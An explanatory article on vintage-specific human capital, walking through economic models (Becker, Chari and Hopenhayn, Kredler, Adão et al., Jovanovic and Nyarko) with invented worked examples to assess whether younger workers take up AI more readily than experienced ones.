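# Vintage-specific human capital: how skills tied to one technology affect adaptation to the next, and whether younger workers take up AI more readily

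## The idea and the argument about younger workers

Vintage-specific human capital is skill that is productive only or mainly with one generation of a technology, which economists call a vintage. They use the idea to explain how technical progress can leave a worker worse off even if the worker forgets nothing. The idea also implies that people with little skill tied to the old technology, mostly the young, should take up a new one sooner and gain more from it. Artificial intelligence (AI) looks like an obvious case for this prediction.

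*The Shelf Life of Incumbent Workers during Accelerating Technological Change* (Janssen and Mohrenweiser, 2018) describes how West Germany trained turners, machinists who shape metal on a lathe. Apprentices who finished in the summer of 1989 had spent three years learning one of three manual machines, for turning, drilling or milling. Meanwhile, computer numerical control (CNC) machines, which combine these processes and follow a program, were spreading through German industry. In 1987, policy makers rewrote the curriculum to require at least eight weeks on CNC programming and at least 26 weeks on non-manual machines. The first apprentices trained under it reached the labour market at the start of 1991.

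Much of what the 1989 turner knows is still useful on the new machine, such as how a particular steel behaves when cut, how to read a drawing, and which surfaces a customer will reject. Skill at feeding the tool into the metal by hand matters far less. The turner also cannot write or debug a program, and at the time a slight mistake in a complex program could damage the machine.

A worker whose manual skill is no longer needed and who cannot program has two separate problems. The first is obsolescence, which means that a skill loses its market value because technology has changed, although the worker still has it. The second is not obsolescence, since a school leaver may be unable to program too. A skill's transferability is the share of it that stays useful with the next technology, and the size of that share matters a great deal.

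### General skill, specific skill and vintages

In *Investment in Human Capital*, Becker (1962) used the title phrase for activities that raise future real income "through the imbedding of resources in people". His examples included schooling, on-the-job training, medical care and vitamins. The part relevant here is the knowledge and skill that raise what a worker can produce and earn. Acquiring them has an immediate cost, even if it is only the output a trainee doesn't produce while learning, and the return comes later.

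In *Investment in Human Capital*, Becker (1994) separated general from specific training. General training is useful in many firms besides the one that provides it, while completely specific training raises productivity only in the firm that provides it. Most training falls between the two, and Becker treated it as the sum of a general and a specific part. A fighter pilot's training is largely specific because it raises productivity in the military but not much elsewhere. One of his examples of general training is that of a machinist who learns the trade in the army and can use it in steel and aircraft firms.

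The German turner's skill is clearly general by Becker's test, since a national curriculum and outside examiners made it possible for every firm in the country to know what a qualified turner could do. Yet part of that skill goes out of use with the manual lathe. Becker's test considers whether a skill keeps its value when the worker changes employers but uses the same machine, while the vintage test considers whether it keeps its value when the employer replaces the machine. A skill is fully general only if it keeps its value through both changes.

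The same reasoning separates vintage-specific skill from skill in an occupation or an industry.

| The skill belongs to | What the turner might know | Change that destroys its value |
|---|---|---|
| A firm | Whom to ask in this works when a delivery is late | Leaving the employer |
| An occupation | How to cut metal to a fine tolerance | Leaving machining |
| An industry | What car makers expect of a part | Leaving the car industry |
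| A vintage | How to feed the tool by hand on a manual lathe | Replacement of the manual lathe |

A worker can suffer the last of these losses while keeping the same employer, job title and industry. Firm-specific skill keeps its value as long as the worker stays with the firm, and Becker argued that firms therefore pay such workers more than they could get elsewhere, to discourage them from quitting. Higher pay can't protect a turner's skill on a manual lathe in the same way, because it doesn't keep the lathe competitive. The turner can take the skill to a firm that still runs the old machines, for as long as such firms exist. This is part of what Chari and Hopenhayn (1991) set out to model in *Vintage Human Capital, Growth, and Diffusion of New Technology*.

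The word "vintage" came into this field by way of machines. In Robert Solow's growth models of 1956 and 1957, output is y = zF(k, l), where k is capital, l is labour and z is the state of technology. A rise in z improves every machine at once, including those already on the factory floor. Greenwood and Jovanovic (2001), in *Accounting for Growth*, quote Solow's own later complaint about the assumption that "old and new capital equipment participate equally in technical progress". In his 1960 model most of the action moves to investment. Output is y = F(k, l), and the capital stock changes according to

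dk/dt = qi − δk,

where i is investment, δ is the rate of physical wear, and q is the amount of effective machinery that one unit of output buys. When q rises, only new machines are better. An old one keeps the q of the year in which the firm bought it. If q grows by 4 percent a year, which is about what Greenwood and Jovanovic estimate for American equipment after the war, then a ten-year-old machine in perfect repair counts for about two thirds of a new one that cost the same.

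Greenwood and Jovanovic extend the point to people. New machines require new human capital because workers and managers have to learn to use them, and what they learn is at least partly specific to the technology. Unlike a machine, a worker can retrain, at a cost, so the theory has to explain the decision to retrain as well as the lost value of old skills.

Much of the skill tied to a technology comes from learning by doing, in which workers become more productive by using the technology repeatedly, without formal training. Kenneth Arrow put the idea into growth theory in 1962. Geanakoplos, in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, recounts that Arrow was struck by a 1936 finding by the engineer T. P. Wright. Wright reported that the labour needed to build the Nth airframe is bN^(−1/3), where b is the labour for the first. By this formula, the eighth airframe takes half as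 much labour as the first, but the labour doesn't halve again until the sixty-fourth.

Arrow's model concerned an industry rather than a worker. Makers of capital goods become more efficient as the industry's cumulative output grows, at no direct cost to any of them, but the firms that use the machines have no learning curve. Greenwood and Jovanovic add a curve for users, whose productivity with a given technology starts low and rises towards a ceiling. The faster technology is advancing, the more users have to learn at the start. Applied to one person, this means that a turner with twenty years' practice is at the flat top of the old curve and starts near the bottom of a new, higher one when a CNC machine arrives. Some of what the turner learned on the old curve is codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach. The rest is tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and is hard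 to put into words.

### The argument in five premises

Put together, these ideas give an argument about age and AI.

1. Part of what workers learn is useful only with the technology on which they learned it.
2. Workers who have more of this skill gain less by switching to a new technology, or lose.
3. Younger workers have less of it.
4. AI is a new vintage for the tasks in question.
5. No other advantage of experience outweighs this loss.

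So younger workers will adopt AI sooner and benefit more from it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an expert makes 100 parts a day on the old machine and a beginner makes 60, while someone with no useful experience makes 90 on the new one. If none of the expert's lead of 40 carries over, the beginner gains 30 parts a day by switching and the expert loses 10. If half of it carries over, the expert makes 110 on the new machine and gains 10, still less than the beginner's 30. If all of it carries over, both gain 30 and age makes no difference. If judgement matters enough on the new machine to widen the lead to 50, the expert makes 140 and gains 40, more than the beginner.

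Premise 5 rules out a widening lead, but this is a serious possibility. The traditional vintage model stresses skills that transfer badly from one technology to the next. Weinberg (2002), in *New technologies, skills obsolescence, and skill complementarity*, contrasts this with an alternative in which new technologies complement skills that workers already have, and so are more useful to experienced workers. For example, an AI system might be more useful to a senior lawyer who can tell at a glance that its draft misstates the law. Both forces can operate in the same job, and we cannot tell from theory alone which is larger.

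Premise 3 is true only on average. The turner who qualified in 1989 was probably in his or her early twenties and already had three years of training on a manual machine, while a 45-year-old who moved into machining in 1991 and learned on CNC equipment had no manual training. The important distinction is between incumbents, many of them young, who are already in the occupation when the technology arrives, and new entrants, who join afterwards.

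Premise 4 is harder to judge than the corresponding premise about lathes. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026), a study of schooling, experience and generative AI, gives a reason to accept it, because it treats part of experienced workers' know-how as tied to routines and technologies that AI changes. But a CNC machine replaced the manual lathe, whereas a lawyer who starts drafting with AI still deals with the same statutes, clients and courts. The lawyer also instructs the system in ordinary language, which is much closer to existing skills than CNC programming was to turning. It is safer to apply the premise task by task, since AI may be a new vintage for drafting a contract but hardly one for negotiating it.

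A further difficulty is that the conclusion could be true even if premise 1 were false. Lipowski (2024), in *No Kids, No Tech*, builds a framework in which training new entrants in vintage-specific skills sacrifices the least output, because they produce little to begin with. An experienced machinist who spends eight weeks learning to program gives up eight weeks of skilled output, while a trainee gives up very little. An employer might therefore send the trainee on the course even if all the machinist's experience carried over. So early adoption by the young is, by itself, weak evidence that old skills hinder adoption.

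### Age, experience, cohort and career horizon

The term "younger workers" conflates at least four characteristics. A 55-year-old differs from a 30-year-old in age, and usually in years of experience, birth cohort and career horizon, meaning the working years left to recoup the effort of learning something new. Each of these could produce an age gap in AI use for a different reason.

Age itself would matter if people learn new tools more slowly as they grow older. The vintage argument is about experience, and strictly only experience with the technology that AI changes. Wage studies seldom observe even total work experience. They commonly use potential experience, the years since a person left school, which treats a decade working at a lathe the same as a decade out of work. Cohort matters because people learn what schools and employers are teaching when they start out. The turner of 1989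 and the CNC graduate of early 1991 may be only a couple of years apart in age, but they have different vintages of skill.

A worker's career horizon, the number of years left before retirement, affects whether training pays off. Suppose a course costs a worker 5,000 euros in lost pay and raises later pay by 1,000 euros a year. At 5 percent interest, the course takes six years to pay for itself. A worker who will retire in four years would lose money by taking it, while one with thirty years left would gain, even if the two have the same skills and learn at the same speed.

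These explanations are difficult to separate, and more data of the same kind does not help much. Birth year plus age equals the calendar year, so researchers cannot use a survey from a single year to separate the effects of age and cohort. Following the same people over time holds their cohort fixed, but they age as the technology advances, so those two effects are hard to separate. Better evidence has to come from people for whom age, experience and time to retirement are not linked in the usual way: late entrants to an occupation, workers of the same age with different amounts of practice on the old technology, or workers whose retirement date moves because the law changes.

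### Adopting a tool, working better with it and earning more

Adoption means that a worker actually uses the tool, while AI exposure is an estimate of how far an occupation's tasks overlap with what AI can do. Two accountants with equal exposure may therefore differ in adoption. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, groups the likely reasons for such differences under the worker's human capital, the content of the job and the organisation around it. Job content includes discretion, which matters because people who control their own time and tasks can try out a tool without waiting for a manager. Senior workers probably have more of that freedom, which would make them more likely to adopt AI, contrary to the vintage argument.

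Frequent use does not imply large gains in productivity. A younger employee may use AI all day for work that it improves only slightly, while an older colleague uses it once a week to solve a problem that would otherwise take two days. Output also often falls at first while people learn a new technology, so an early measurement can make a good decision to adopt it look bad.

Nor does higher productivity go straight into pay. Becker's analysis of training explains one reason. If C is the full cost of training, MP′ is what the trainee could have produced without it, and a is the share of the return that the firm will collect, then the wage during training is

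W = MP′ − (1 − a)C.

With general training, the worker bears the whole cost by accepting a low wage during training and collects the whole return later. With specific training, the firm and the worker share the cost and the return, and afterwards the worker is paid less than the value of what he or she produces. A young employee who learns AI on the job could therefore become more productive well before earning more, and if the skill is useful only inside the firm, the employee's pay may never reflect the full gain.

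Younger workers' pay and job prospects also depend on demand for their work. A labour-augmenting technology makes workers more productive at tasks they still do, while a labour-saving one takes over tasks they used to do and so lowers demand for their labour. An AI system can do both in the same office. It may let one junior analyst do the work of two, so the employer then wants fewer junior analysts. Younger workers could therefore use AI the most and improve the most with it, yet their pay and job prospects could still worsen.

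## Why old technologies survive when every technology needs its own skills

In Chari and Hopenhayn's 1991 model, many young workers start on an old technology rather than the newest one, even though they have the least skill tied to old technology and everyone is rational and knows which technology is best. They do so because an old technology already has experienced workers. Working alongside them, a newcomer can earn more at first than on a better technology that nobody yet knows how to use.

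### A model with two-period lives

In the model, each person works for two periods, so a period is half a working life, or perhaps twenty years. At any moment half the workers are young and half are old. A new vintage arrives every period and is better than the previous one by a fixed proportion. Anyone can still use earlier vintages.

A young person starts without skill and picks a vintage. After working with it for one period, the person is skilled in that vintage and no other. An old person can use this skill or start again as a novice on another vintage. The assumption that no skill transfers between vintages is extreme, and *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1996) relaxes it by making the loss of expertise depend on the size of the technological leap.

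Within a vintage, novices and skilled workers complement each other, meaning that having more of one kind raises what an extra worker of the other kind adds to output. A novice gets more done with experienced machinists to ask, and an experienced machinist gets more done when novices take the simpler jobs. Firms pay workers what they add to output, so pay depends on both the quality of the vintage and who else is using it.

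The young compare pay over their whole lives. Let w(a) be what a novice earns on a vintage that is a periods old. Let v(a+1) be what the same person will earn next period as a skilled worker, when the vintage is one period older, and let β be the weight people give to next period's pay. If the young enter several vintages at once, the sum

w(a) + βv(a+1)

must be the same for all of those vintages, since otherwise everyone would avoid the ones that paid less. This condition keeps old vintages alive. When too few novices enter an old vintage, its skilled workers are short of help, and firms raise novices' pay until some of the young come.

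### An example with three vintages

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the model. Each generation has 100 people, each vintage is 20 percent better than the one before, and people value next period's pay as much as this period's (β = 1). On the middle vintage, two skilled workers and three novices produce 228 units as a team, but would produce only 153 working separately.

| Vintage | Novices | Skilled workers | All users | Novice's pay now | Same person's pay next period | Lifetime pay |
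|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | 40 | 0 | 40 | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Middle | 60 | 40 | 100 | 36 | 54 | 90 |
| Oldest | 0 | 60 | 60 | 40 if anyone entered | 45 | 85 |

A novice on the newest vintage earns only 18 because there is nobody to learn from or work with. Next period, that person will earn 72 as one of only 40 people who know the technology, with 60 novices to help. A novice on the middle vintage starts at twice the pay but ends up skilled in a technology that no novice enters. Both choices are worth 90 over a lifetime, so the young are indifferent between them, and 40 enter the newest vintage while 60 enter the middle one. Nobody enters the oldest vintage because its lifetime total would be only 85.

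If all 100 young people went to the newest vintage in every period, each would earn 18 now and about 65 later, because they would have no novices to work with once they were skilled. The total is about 83. The first person to join the middle vintage instead would have many skilled workers to help and no competition from other novices, and would earn 48 now and 54 later, or 102 in all. Others would follow, so an economy where all the young use the newest vintage can't last.

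The 60 old people on the oldest vintage stay there because they earn 45 each, while a novice earns 36 on the middle vintage and 18 on the newest. If they switched, they would lose their skill and have no second period in which to use a new one.

This makes the model's prediction about age narrower than the popular claim that young people readily adopt new technology. Everyone on the newest vintage in the example is young, but most young people are on another vintage, with 40 choosing the newest and 60 the middle one. All of them have the same ability and foresight, so the 60 are no slower or more timid than the 40. A survey showing that early adopters in this economy are young would therefore not show that a typical young worker is an early adopter.

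### The single peak and the effect of faster progress

Chari and Hopenhayn prove that the number of skilled workers rises with the age of the vintage to a single peak and then falls. This happens because the ratio of novices to skilled workers falls as a vintage ages. Novices in an older vintage must be paid more at the start, because the skill they acquire there will soon be worth less. Since the vintage is also falling further behind the newest one, it can pay them more only if each novice has more skilled colleagues. In the example, the newest vintage has novices and no skilled workers, the middle one has 1.5 novices for each skilled worker, and the oldest has no novices.

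Today's novices are the next period's skilled workers, so a vintage's skilled workforce grows in the next period if it has more novices than skilled workers now and shrinks if it has fewer. The ratio of novices to skilled workers only falls, so it can drop below one only once, and the skilled workforce has a single peak. In the example, a vintage has no skilled workers when it appears, then 40, then 60, and then none because everyone who knew it has retired.

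Under general conditions, total use of a technology also peaks some time after it appears. A vintage in the example has 40 users when it appears, 100 one period (about twenty years) later and 60 in its last period. Economists call this lag slow diffusion, meaning that a technology spreads gradually after it first becomes available. In the example, the best available technology is never the most widely used one.

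Faster technical change moves skilled workers towards more recent vintages, so technologies spread sooner. If each vintage in the example were 30 percent better than the last instead of 20 percent, two thirds of the young would enter the newest vintage, up from 40 percent, given a production function that fits both cases. The middle vintage would then have two skilled workers for every novice. Because novices would be scarce there, their pay would rise from 60 percent of a skilled worker's to about 69 percent.

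The change in pay holds beyond this example. Chari and Hopenhayn (1986), in *Vintage Human Capital and the Diffusion of New Technology*, found that faster progress raises the relative wage of unskilled workers in every vintage. Since the unskilled workers in the example are all young, faster progress narrows the pay gap between young and old workers using the same technology. So the young can gain from faster progress even if they work with an old technology, which the simple argument about early adoption leaves out.

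### Diffusion lags and whether they are wasteful

The 1986 version of the model also includes a proof that the equilibrium is Pareto optimal, meaning nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. Slow diffusion in this model is therefore not a sign of ignorance, fear of change or market failure. If a government ordered all the young in the example onto the newest vintage, output would drop at once from 7,980 to 6,660, because the skilled workers on the middle vintage would lose their novices. In every later period, output would be about 10 percent lower than without the order.

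That result assumes that young workers know the value of the experience they accept low pay to get. Jovanovic and Nyarko (1994), in *The Transfer of Human Capital*, drop this assumption. In their model, too, people live for two periods, and an apprentice learns by watching a foreman. The foreman knows how good his own methods are, but the apprentice can't tell before joining. Some foremen therefore attract apprentices who would not join if they knew how good the methods were, and poor methods survive longer than they should. If a planner could tax training in the old technologies, more young people would start new ones. To support the idea that people learn by watching, Jovanovic and Nyarko use a survey of about 2,000 employers, in which new workers spent about five times as long watching others as in formal training during their first three months.

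The two models give the same reason why the young join old technologies but differ on whether too many do. A subsidy for workers who learn a new technology is therefore wasteful in the first model but may be useful in the second.

In practice, new technologies spread slowly enough that the delay needs explaining. Greenwood and Jovanovic report on a study of 265 innovations, which took 41 years on average to go from 10 percent to 90 percent of their eventual use. In the United States, the steam locomotive took 54 years to cover that range, while the diesel locomotive, which they regard as a smaller innovation, took 12.

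Forty-one years is about the length of a working life, which is consistent with technologies spreading as one generation replaces another. But Greenwood and Jovanovic list several other reasons for such lags. A firm that has already paid for its old machines may sensibly keep running them for years, as many American factories did with steam and water power when electricity arrived. Some firms wait to learn from the mistakes of early adopters, and others don't know that the technology exists or would suit them. Potential users also differ in how much they stand to gain, as farmers did with hybrid corn. We can't tell which of these reasons applies from slow diffusion alone. Evidence about wages and the ages of the people who move is more useful, because durable machines alone would not make experience especially well paid in new technologies.

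### Longer careers

Two periods are too few to show how pay changes over a career. Kredler (2007), in *Experience vs. Obsolescence*, keeps Chari and Hopenhayn's vintages but makes time continuous and gives each vintage a ladder of increasingly difficult tasks. Everyone enters a vintage at the bottom, and anyone who leaves it loses all experience in it. The cost per year of climbing rises with the square of the speed, so reaching a given rung in half the time costs twice as much in total. People on different rungs complement each other, as novices and skilled workers do in the original model.

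Someone who joins a young vintage starts on low pay because there are few experienced people to work with. That scarcity also means the first people to gain experience earn a great deal, so pay rises steeply and people hurry to learn. Someone who joins an old vintage starts on higher pay because experienced colleagues are plentiful, but for the same reason, further experience adds little to their pay. By the time firms abandon the vintage, pay no longer rises with experience.

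Workers in this model are identical and can start with any technology, so every career that people choose has the same value after learning costs. Steep pay growth in a new technology therefore doesn't prove that its early users are more able or better off over their lives. They accept lower pay and harder learning at first, and higher pay later makes up for both.

Pay at any point in a career changes for three reasons:

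growth in pay = gain from learning + gain from a better mix of colleagues − loss from crowding

The last term can outweigh the other two, so some early entrants see their real wages fall late in their careers even though they have forgotten nothing. They learned the skill quickly and at great cost while it was scarce, and others have since learned it more slowly and cheaply. Kredler calls this a form of obsolescence, but the immediate cause is the growing supply of the skill, which would lower its price even if no better technology appeared.

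Kredler compares these patterns with findings by the economists Claudio Michelacci and Vincenzo Quadrini that fast-growing firms start workers on lower pay and reward years of service more. The match is encouraging, but a vintage is not the same thing as a firm, and several of the patterns come from a simulation with one set of parameters rather than from a proof. Kredler also concedes that the ladder doesn't resemble the hierarchies of real firms, because towards the end of a vintage's life it has more people on the top rungs than on the bottom ones. *Vintage human capital and learning curves* (Kredler 2014), a later version with a fixed learning curve, shows more firmly that experience always earns a premium, which shrinks as the technology ages.

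Workers in Kredler's 2007 model live forever and never retire, so the remaining life of the technology limits the return on their learning. Two people of the same age can therefore have very different wage growth if one joined a young vintage and the other an old one. Comparing only age groups would miss this difference.

### Moving existing workers or waiting for new ones

If workers could transfer none of their skills to a new technology, the economy would have to wait for new generations to supply the skills it needs. In practice, workers can transfer some of their skills, and how much they can transfer should affect how fast the economy adjusts. Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024) study this in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, using a model and a century of American data.

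Their model has two kinds of production, one of which suddenly becomes more productive. Workers differ in how much more or less productive they are in one than in the other. Where these differences are large, the authors describe skill specificity as strong. Incumbents keep the skills they have, though they can move if the pay is good enough. New entrants choose their skills after seeing what has happened to pay. In percentage changes, the labour that a generation supplies to the improved kind of production, relative to the other kind, is

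η × (relative wage now) + ψ × (present value of relative wages when the generation started work).

The first term applies to everyone, while the second differs between generations. When skills are highly specific to one technology, η is low because incumbents move only for a large pay rise.

Just after the innovation, no new generation has arrived, so only η matters. If productivity rises by g percent, and θ measures how strongly employers' demand responds to the relative wage, then the relative wage rises at once by

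(θ − 1)g / (θ + η) percent.

Suppose θ is 3, the paper's value, and productivity rises by 10 percent. If η is 0, the relative wage rises by 6.7 percent and no incumbent moves. If η is 3, incumbents raise relative employment by 10 percent and the relative wage rises by only 3.3 percent. The age gap therefore grows for two reasons when skills are specific. Older workers stay with the old technology, and their absence from the new one keeps pay there high, which gives young workers a stronger reason to learn the new skills.

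Adão and colleagues compare the spread of information and communication technologies (ICT) after 1980 with that of manufacturing innovations, such as electric power and assembly lines, after 1900. Using census data on men aged 16 to 64, they test whether occupations more exposed to the new technologies grew faster over the next four decades. An occupation counts as more exposed if more of its workers were, at the start, in industries that used the new technologies heavily. For the early period, this means manufacturing industries. The analysis covers 310 occupations for ICT and 201 for manufacturing.

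| | ICT, from 1980 | Manufacturing, from 1900 |
|---|---|---|
| When relative employment rose | Only after 2000 | By 1920 |
| Rise over about 40 years for one standard deviation more exposure | About 10 percent | About 20 percent |
| Relative pay | Rose quickly in the 1980s, then faded after 2000 | Little change up to 1930 |
| How much larger the response was among men aged 16–29 than among men aged 30–64 | 124 percent | 21 percent |

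In the ICT case, pay in these occupations rose some two decades before employment did, which suggests that employers wanted more people early on and couldn't get them. If demand had grown slowly because computers spread slowly, pay and employment would have risen gradually together. Among men aged 30 to 64, the employment response to ICT was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero throughout.

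A weakness of the age comparison is that by 2019 the older group no longer consisted of people whose careers were well under way when ICT arrived, since none of them had been much over 27 in 1980. Another calculation by Adão and colleagues handles this better by separating changes common to all birth cohorts from changes specific to each. Differences between cohorts account for all the relative growth of highly exposed occupations in the ICT period, while changes common to all cohorts account for almost all of it in the manufacturing period.

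To test whether skills explain the contrast, the authors measure how much each occupation relies on manual, routine and cognitive tasks. If x and y are the shares of a task in two occupations, the distance between the occupations is the sum of x log(x/y) over the three tasks. The distance is zero when two occupations have the same task shares. It is about 0.44 between an occupation that is 60 percent cognitive, 20 percent routine and 20 percent manual and one that is 20 percent cognitive, 20 percent routine and 60 percent manual.

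Occupations more exposed to ICT were further from the rest of the economy on this measure, though the evidence is only suggestive (the estimate is 0.144, with a standard error of 0.082). The estimate for manufacturing is very close to zero. Among occupations equally exposed to ICT, those with more unusual tasks had weaker employment growth and stronger wage growth, as one would expect if outsiders found them hard to enter.

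### A technology that older workers could move to

If people of all ages can easily acquire the skills for a technology, the theory predicts that older and younger workers will move towards it at similar rates, employment in it will grow quickly, and relative pay will hardly change. In the three-vintage example, if skilled workers could transfer all their skill to the newest vintage, everyone would use it as soon as it arrived.

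The closest case in the data, American manufacturing after 1900, fits this pattern. Both age groups moved into the exposed occupations in every decade, and the 21 percent difference between them is not statistically significant. They moved even though changing occupation was probably harder then, since many new factory workers had to leave the countryside for a city, with little insurance if the job fell through. Age alone therefore didn't stop men over 30 from changing occupation when a new technology raised demand elsewhere.

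It is less clear that the skills were easy to learn. The most exposed occupations included machinists, toolmakers and millwrights, whose trades take a long time to master. The distance measure uses only three kinds of task, so it may place a farm labourer close to a toolmaker because both do manual work. The authors also had to assume that occupations ranked much the same by task in 1900 as in the late twentieth century, because they lacked detailed data for the earlier period. The First World War and the Depression could also have affected the results, although the authors find similar results when they measure exposure by an industry's use of electricity.

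Adão and colleagues test other explanations by changing one feature of their model at a time. Cheaper schooling in the early 1900s would have helped young people acquire new skills, and shorter working lives would have replaced generations faster, but neither can explain why older men moved as well. Only a change in η reproduces the employment, pay and age patterns together. They set η to zero for ICT and make it extremely large for manufacturing, but acknowledge that they haven't shown that task distance accounts for all of this difference.

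In the ICT version of the model, people already working when the technology arrives can expect about half of the eventual shift in employment to come after their lifetimes. In the manufacturing version, almost all of it comes within their lifetimes. Raising η from 0 to 3 halves the share that comes after their lifetimes and cuts the welfare loss from slow adjustment by about a third. Retraining older workers has a similar effect, so the technology alone doesn't determine the division between generations.

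Adão and colleagues leave open whether AI will resemble ICT or early manufacturing. Their model suggests that if, early on, pay climbs in the activities that benefit but few older workers move into them, most of the adjustment will probably have to wait for new entrants. Older workers may still take up AI readily in the jobs they already have, even if they seldom move into the occupations that AI expands. In German data that Adão and colleagues examined, older and younger workers in occupations with similar exposure to ICT reported similar use of computers and the internet.

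## When expertise makes a worker keep the old technology

In Chari and Hopenhayn's model, skilled workers on the oldest vintage stay there because none of their skill would transfer to a newer one. If some of it does transfer, an expert has more to lose by switching but also brings more to the new technology. Jovanovic and Nyarko work out which effect is larger in *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology*, a 1994 working paper published as an article in 1996. The article's abstract highlights a worker so skilled with one technology that he never switches again, and someone less skilled overtakes him. The same equations also allow the opposite, where the expert switches first and the novice holds back.

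### Learning to hit an unknown target

A worker in the model repeats one decision, such as choosing the cutting speed on a lathe. Each job has an ideal speed, and output falls with the square of the distance between that speed and the one the worker chose. Part of the ideal stays the same while the worker uses the technology, and part changes from job to job. *A Bayesian Learning Model Fitted to a Variety of Empirical Learning Curves* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1995) gives the example of a surgeon, for whom the constant part is the best way, on average, to perform an operation, and the rest depends on the patient.

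The worker doesn't know the constant part but learns a little about it from the result of each job. Meanwhile the best policy is to aim at the current estimate. Let x be the variance of that estimate, which measures how uncertain the worker still is, and let w be the variance of the job-to-job changes, which no amount of experience removes. If a perfect hit produces 1, expected output is

1 − x − w.

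An expert has a small x and a novice has a large one. One more job reduces x to

wx / (w + x),

so with w at 0.1, a novice who starts at 0.4 is down to 0.08 after a single job. With enough practice x approaches zero and output approaches a ceiling of 1 − w. After that, only a better technology can raise output.

Each new grade of technology multiplies output by g, which is greater than 1. Its ideal setting resembles the old one but also has an element that is entirely new, with variance e. A worker whose uncertainty about the old technology is x therefore starts on the new one with uncertainty a·x + e, and expects to produce

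g(1 − a·x − w − e)

in the first round. The number a says how far ignorance of the old technology carries over into the new one. It is therefore also a measure of transferability. If a is 0, expert and novice start the new technology as equals, and if a is 1, the whole difference in their uncertainty carries over. A manual can explain some features of a technology, so x and e stand for what people can learn only by using it.

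In the simplest version, workers can move up only one grade at a time and care only about output in the current round.

### An expert who stays and a novice who switches

Suppose each grade is 20 percent better than the last (g = 1.2), half of the old uncertainty carries over (a = 0.5), w is 0.1 and e is 0.2. These numbers are invented.

| | Output if the worker stays | Output if the worker switches | Choice |
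|---|---|---|---|
| Expert (x = 0.05) | 1 − 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.85 | 1.2 × (1 − 0.025 − 0.1 − 0.2) = 0.81 | Stay |
| Novice (x = 0.4) | 1 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.50 | 1.2 × (1 − 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.2) = 0.60 | Switch |

The expert would be better than the novice on either technology. In the first round the expert, using the old technology, produces 0.85, and the novice, using the new one, produces 0.60. But that round reduces the novice's uncertainty about the new technology from 0.4 to 0.08. In the next round the novice produces about 0.98, while the expert, now slightly better on the old technology, produces 0.87. Jovanovic and Nyarko call this overtaking. In the long run the novice reaches 1.08 and the expert 0.90.

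More practice on the old technology makes the expert more reluctant to switch. The expert would lose 0.04 by switching in the first round, but 0.06 after learning everything there was to learn about the old technology. For the same reason, the novice switches once, becomes an expert, and turns down the next technology. With these numbers, a worker gains by switching only if x is above 0.15, and the novice's x is down to 0.08 by the second round.

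A slightly larger improvement per grade changes the long-run outcome. If g is 1.25, the dividing line falls from 0.15 to about 0.067, while the uncertainty of someone who switches in every round settles at about 0.070. Two workers with x at 0.06 and 0.07 produce 0.84 and 0.83 in the first round. The first never switches and produces 0.89 in the tenth round, while the second switches in every round and by then produces about 6.2. Ten such improvements in a row are unlikely, but the example shows how small differences in initial skill can lead to inequality that keeps growing, which is why Jovanovic and Nyarko thought this case was probably the most interesting one.

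### When the expert is the one who switches

Subtracting the output from staying from the output from switching gives

gain from switching = [g(1 − w − e) − (1 − w)] + (1 − a·g)x.

The part in square brackets is the same for everyone, so only the last term depends on skill. Experts are more reluctant to switch than novices only if a·g is below 1, because the gain from switching then rises with x and novices gain more. If a·g is above 1, the gain falls with x and experts gain more.

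This is because each unit of uncertainty reduces output by one unit on the old technology. Only a fraction *a* of the uncertainty remains on the new technology, but each remaining unit reduces output by *g* units, because everything there is on a larger scale. So *a·g* is the expert's lead over the novice on the new technology divided by that lead on the old one. In the first example it is 0.6, and the lead shrinks from 0.35 to 0.21.

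If all of the old uncertainty carries over (a = 1) and the new element falls to 0.1, with g and w unchanged, then a·g is 1.2 and the expert's lead grows from 0.35 to 0.42.

| | Output if the worker stays | Output if the worker switches | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert (x = 0.05) | 0.85 | 1.2 × (1 − 0.05 − 0.1 − 0.1) = 0.90 | Switch |
| Novice (x = 0.4) | 0.50 | 1.2 × (1 − 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.1) = 0.48 | Stay |

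The novice spends one round learning the old technology and then switches technology in every round, as the expert has done from the start. The novice is always one grade behind the expert and in the long run produces about a sixth less. The argument that young people will adopt first depends on novices not falling behind in this way.

A large improvement can favour experts even when little of their knowledge transfers. If a is 0.9, experts gain more once the new technology is at least 12 percent better. If a is 0.5, it has to be more than twice as good. But a technology that is twice as good has probably also changed more of the work, which would lower a, so a big improvement doesn't necessarily raise a·g.

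The condition tells us who gains more from switching, but it doesn't tell us whether anyone switches at all. Karp and Lee (2000), in *Learning-by-Doing and the Choice of Technology: The Role of Patience*, set out the four possibilities. They depend on a·g and on whether e is above or below

(1 − w)(g − 1)/g,

the value at which someone who knew the old technology perfectly would be indifferent. In both examples this is 0.15.

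| | a·g below 1 | a·g above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| e above the threshold | Only less skilled workers switch | Nobody switches |
| e below the threshold | Everyone switches in every round | Only more skilled workers switch |

Overtaking is possible only in the top left cell. The bottom right cell includes cases like one in the 1994 paper, with a = 0.75 and g = 1.54, where the worker uses every technology for exactly two rounds. The worker needs the second round to learn the technology well enough for another switch to be worthwhile. Someone who saw the worker between switches might mistake this need for more expertise for a case of expertise holding the worker back.

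### How much skill a leap destroys

In the first example, moving up one grade raises the expert's uncertainty from 0.05 to 0.225. Moving up two grades would raise it to 0.31, and three to 0.36, so a bigger leap destroys more of the expert's skill. The novice has no skill to lose, and the novice's uncertainty stays at 0.4 however many grades the novice moves up, because the new element adds exactly as much uncertainty as the novice leaves behind.

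Jovanovic and Nyarko derive this loss, whereas Parente (1994), in *Technology Adoption, Learning-by-Doing, and Economic-Growth*, has to assume it. Parente's firms choose which technologies to adopt and when, and they build up expertise between adoptions. Their efficiency q follows the learning curve

dq/dt = b(c − q),

where c is the ceiling and b is the speed of learning. This curve describes practice on one technology well enough, but it implies nothing about how far q falls when a firm moves to another. Parente therefore needs a separate assumption that a bigger leap destroys more expertise. Jovanovic and Nyarko object that the loss ought to depend on how much expertise there was in the first place, and in their model it does.

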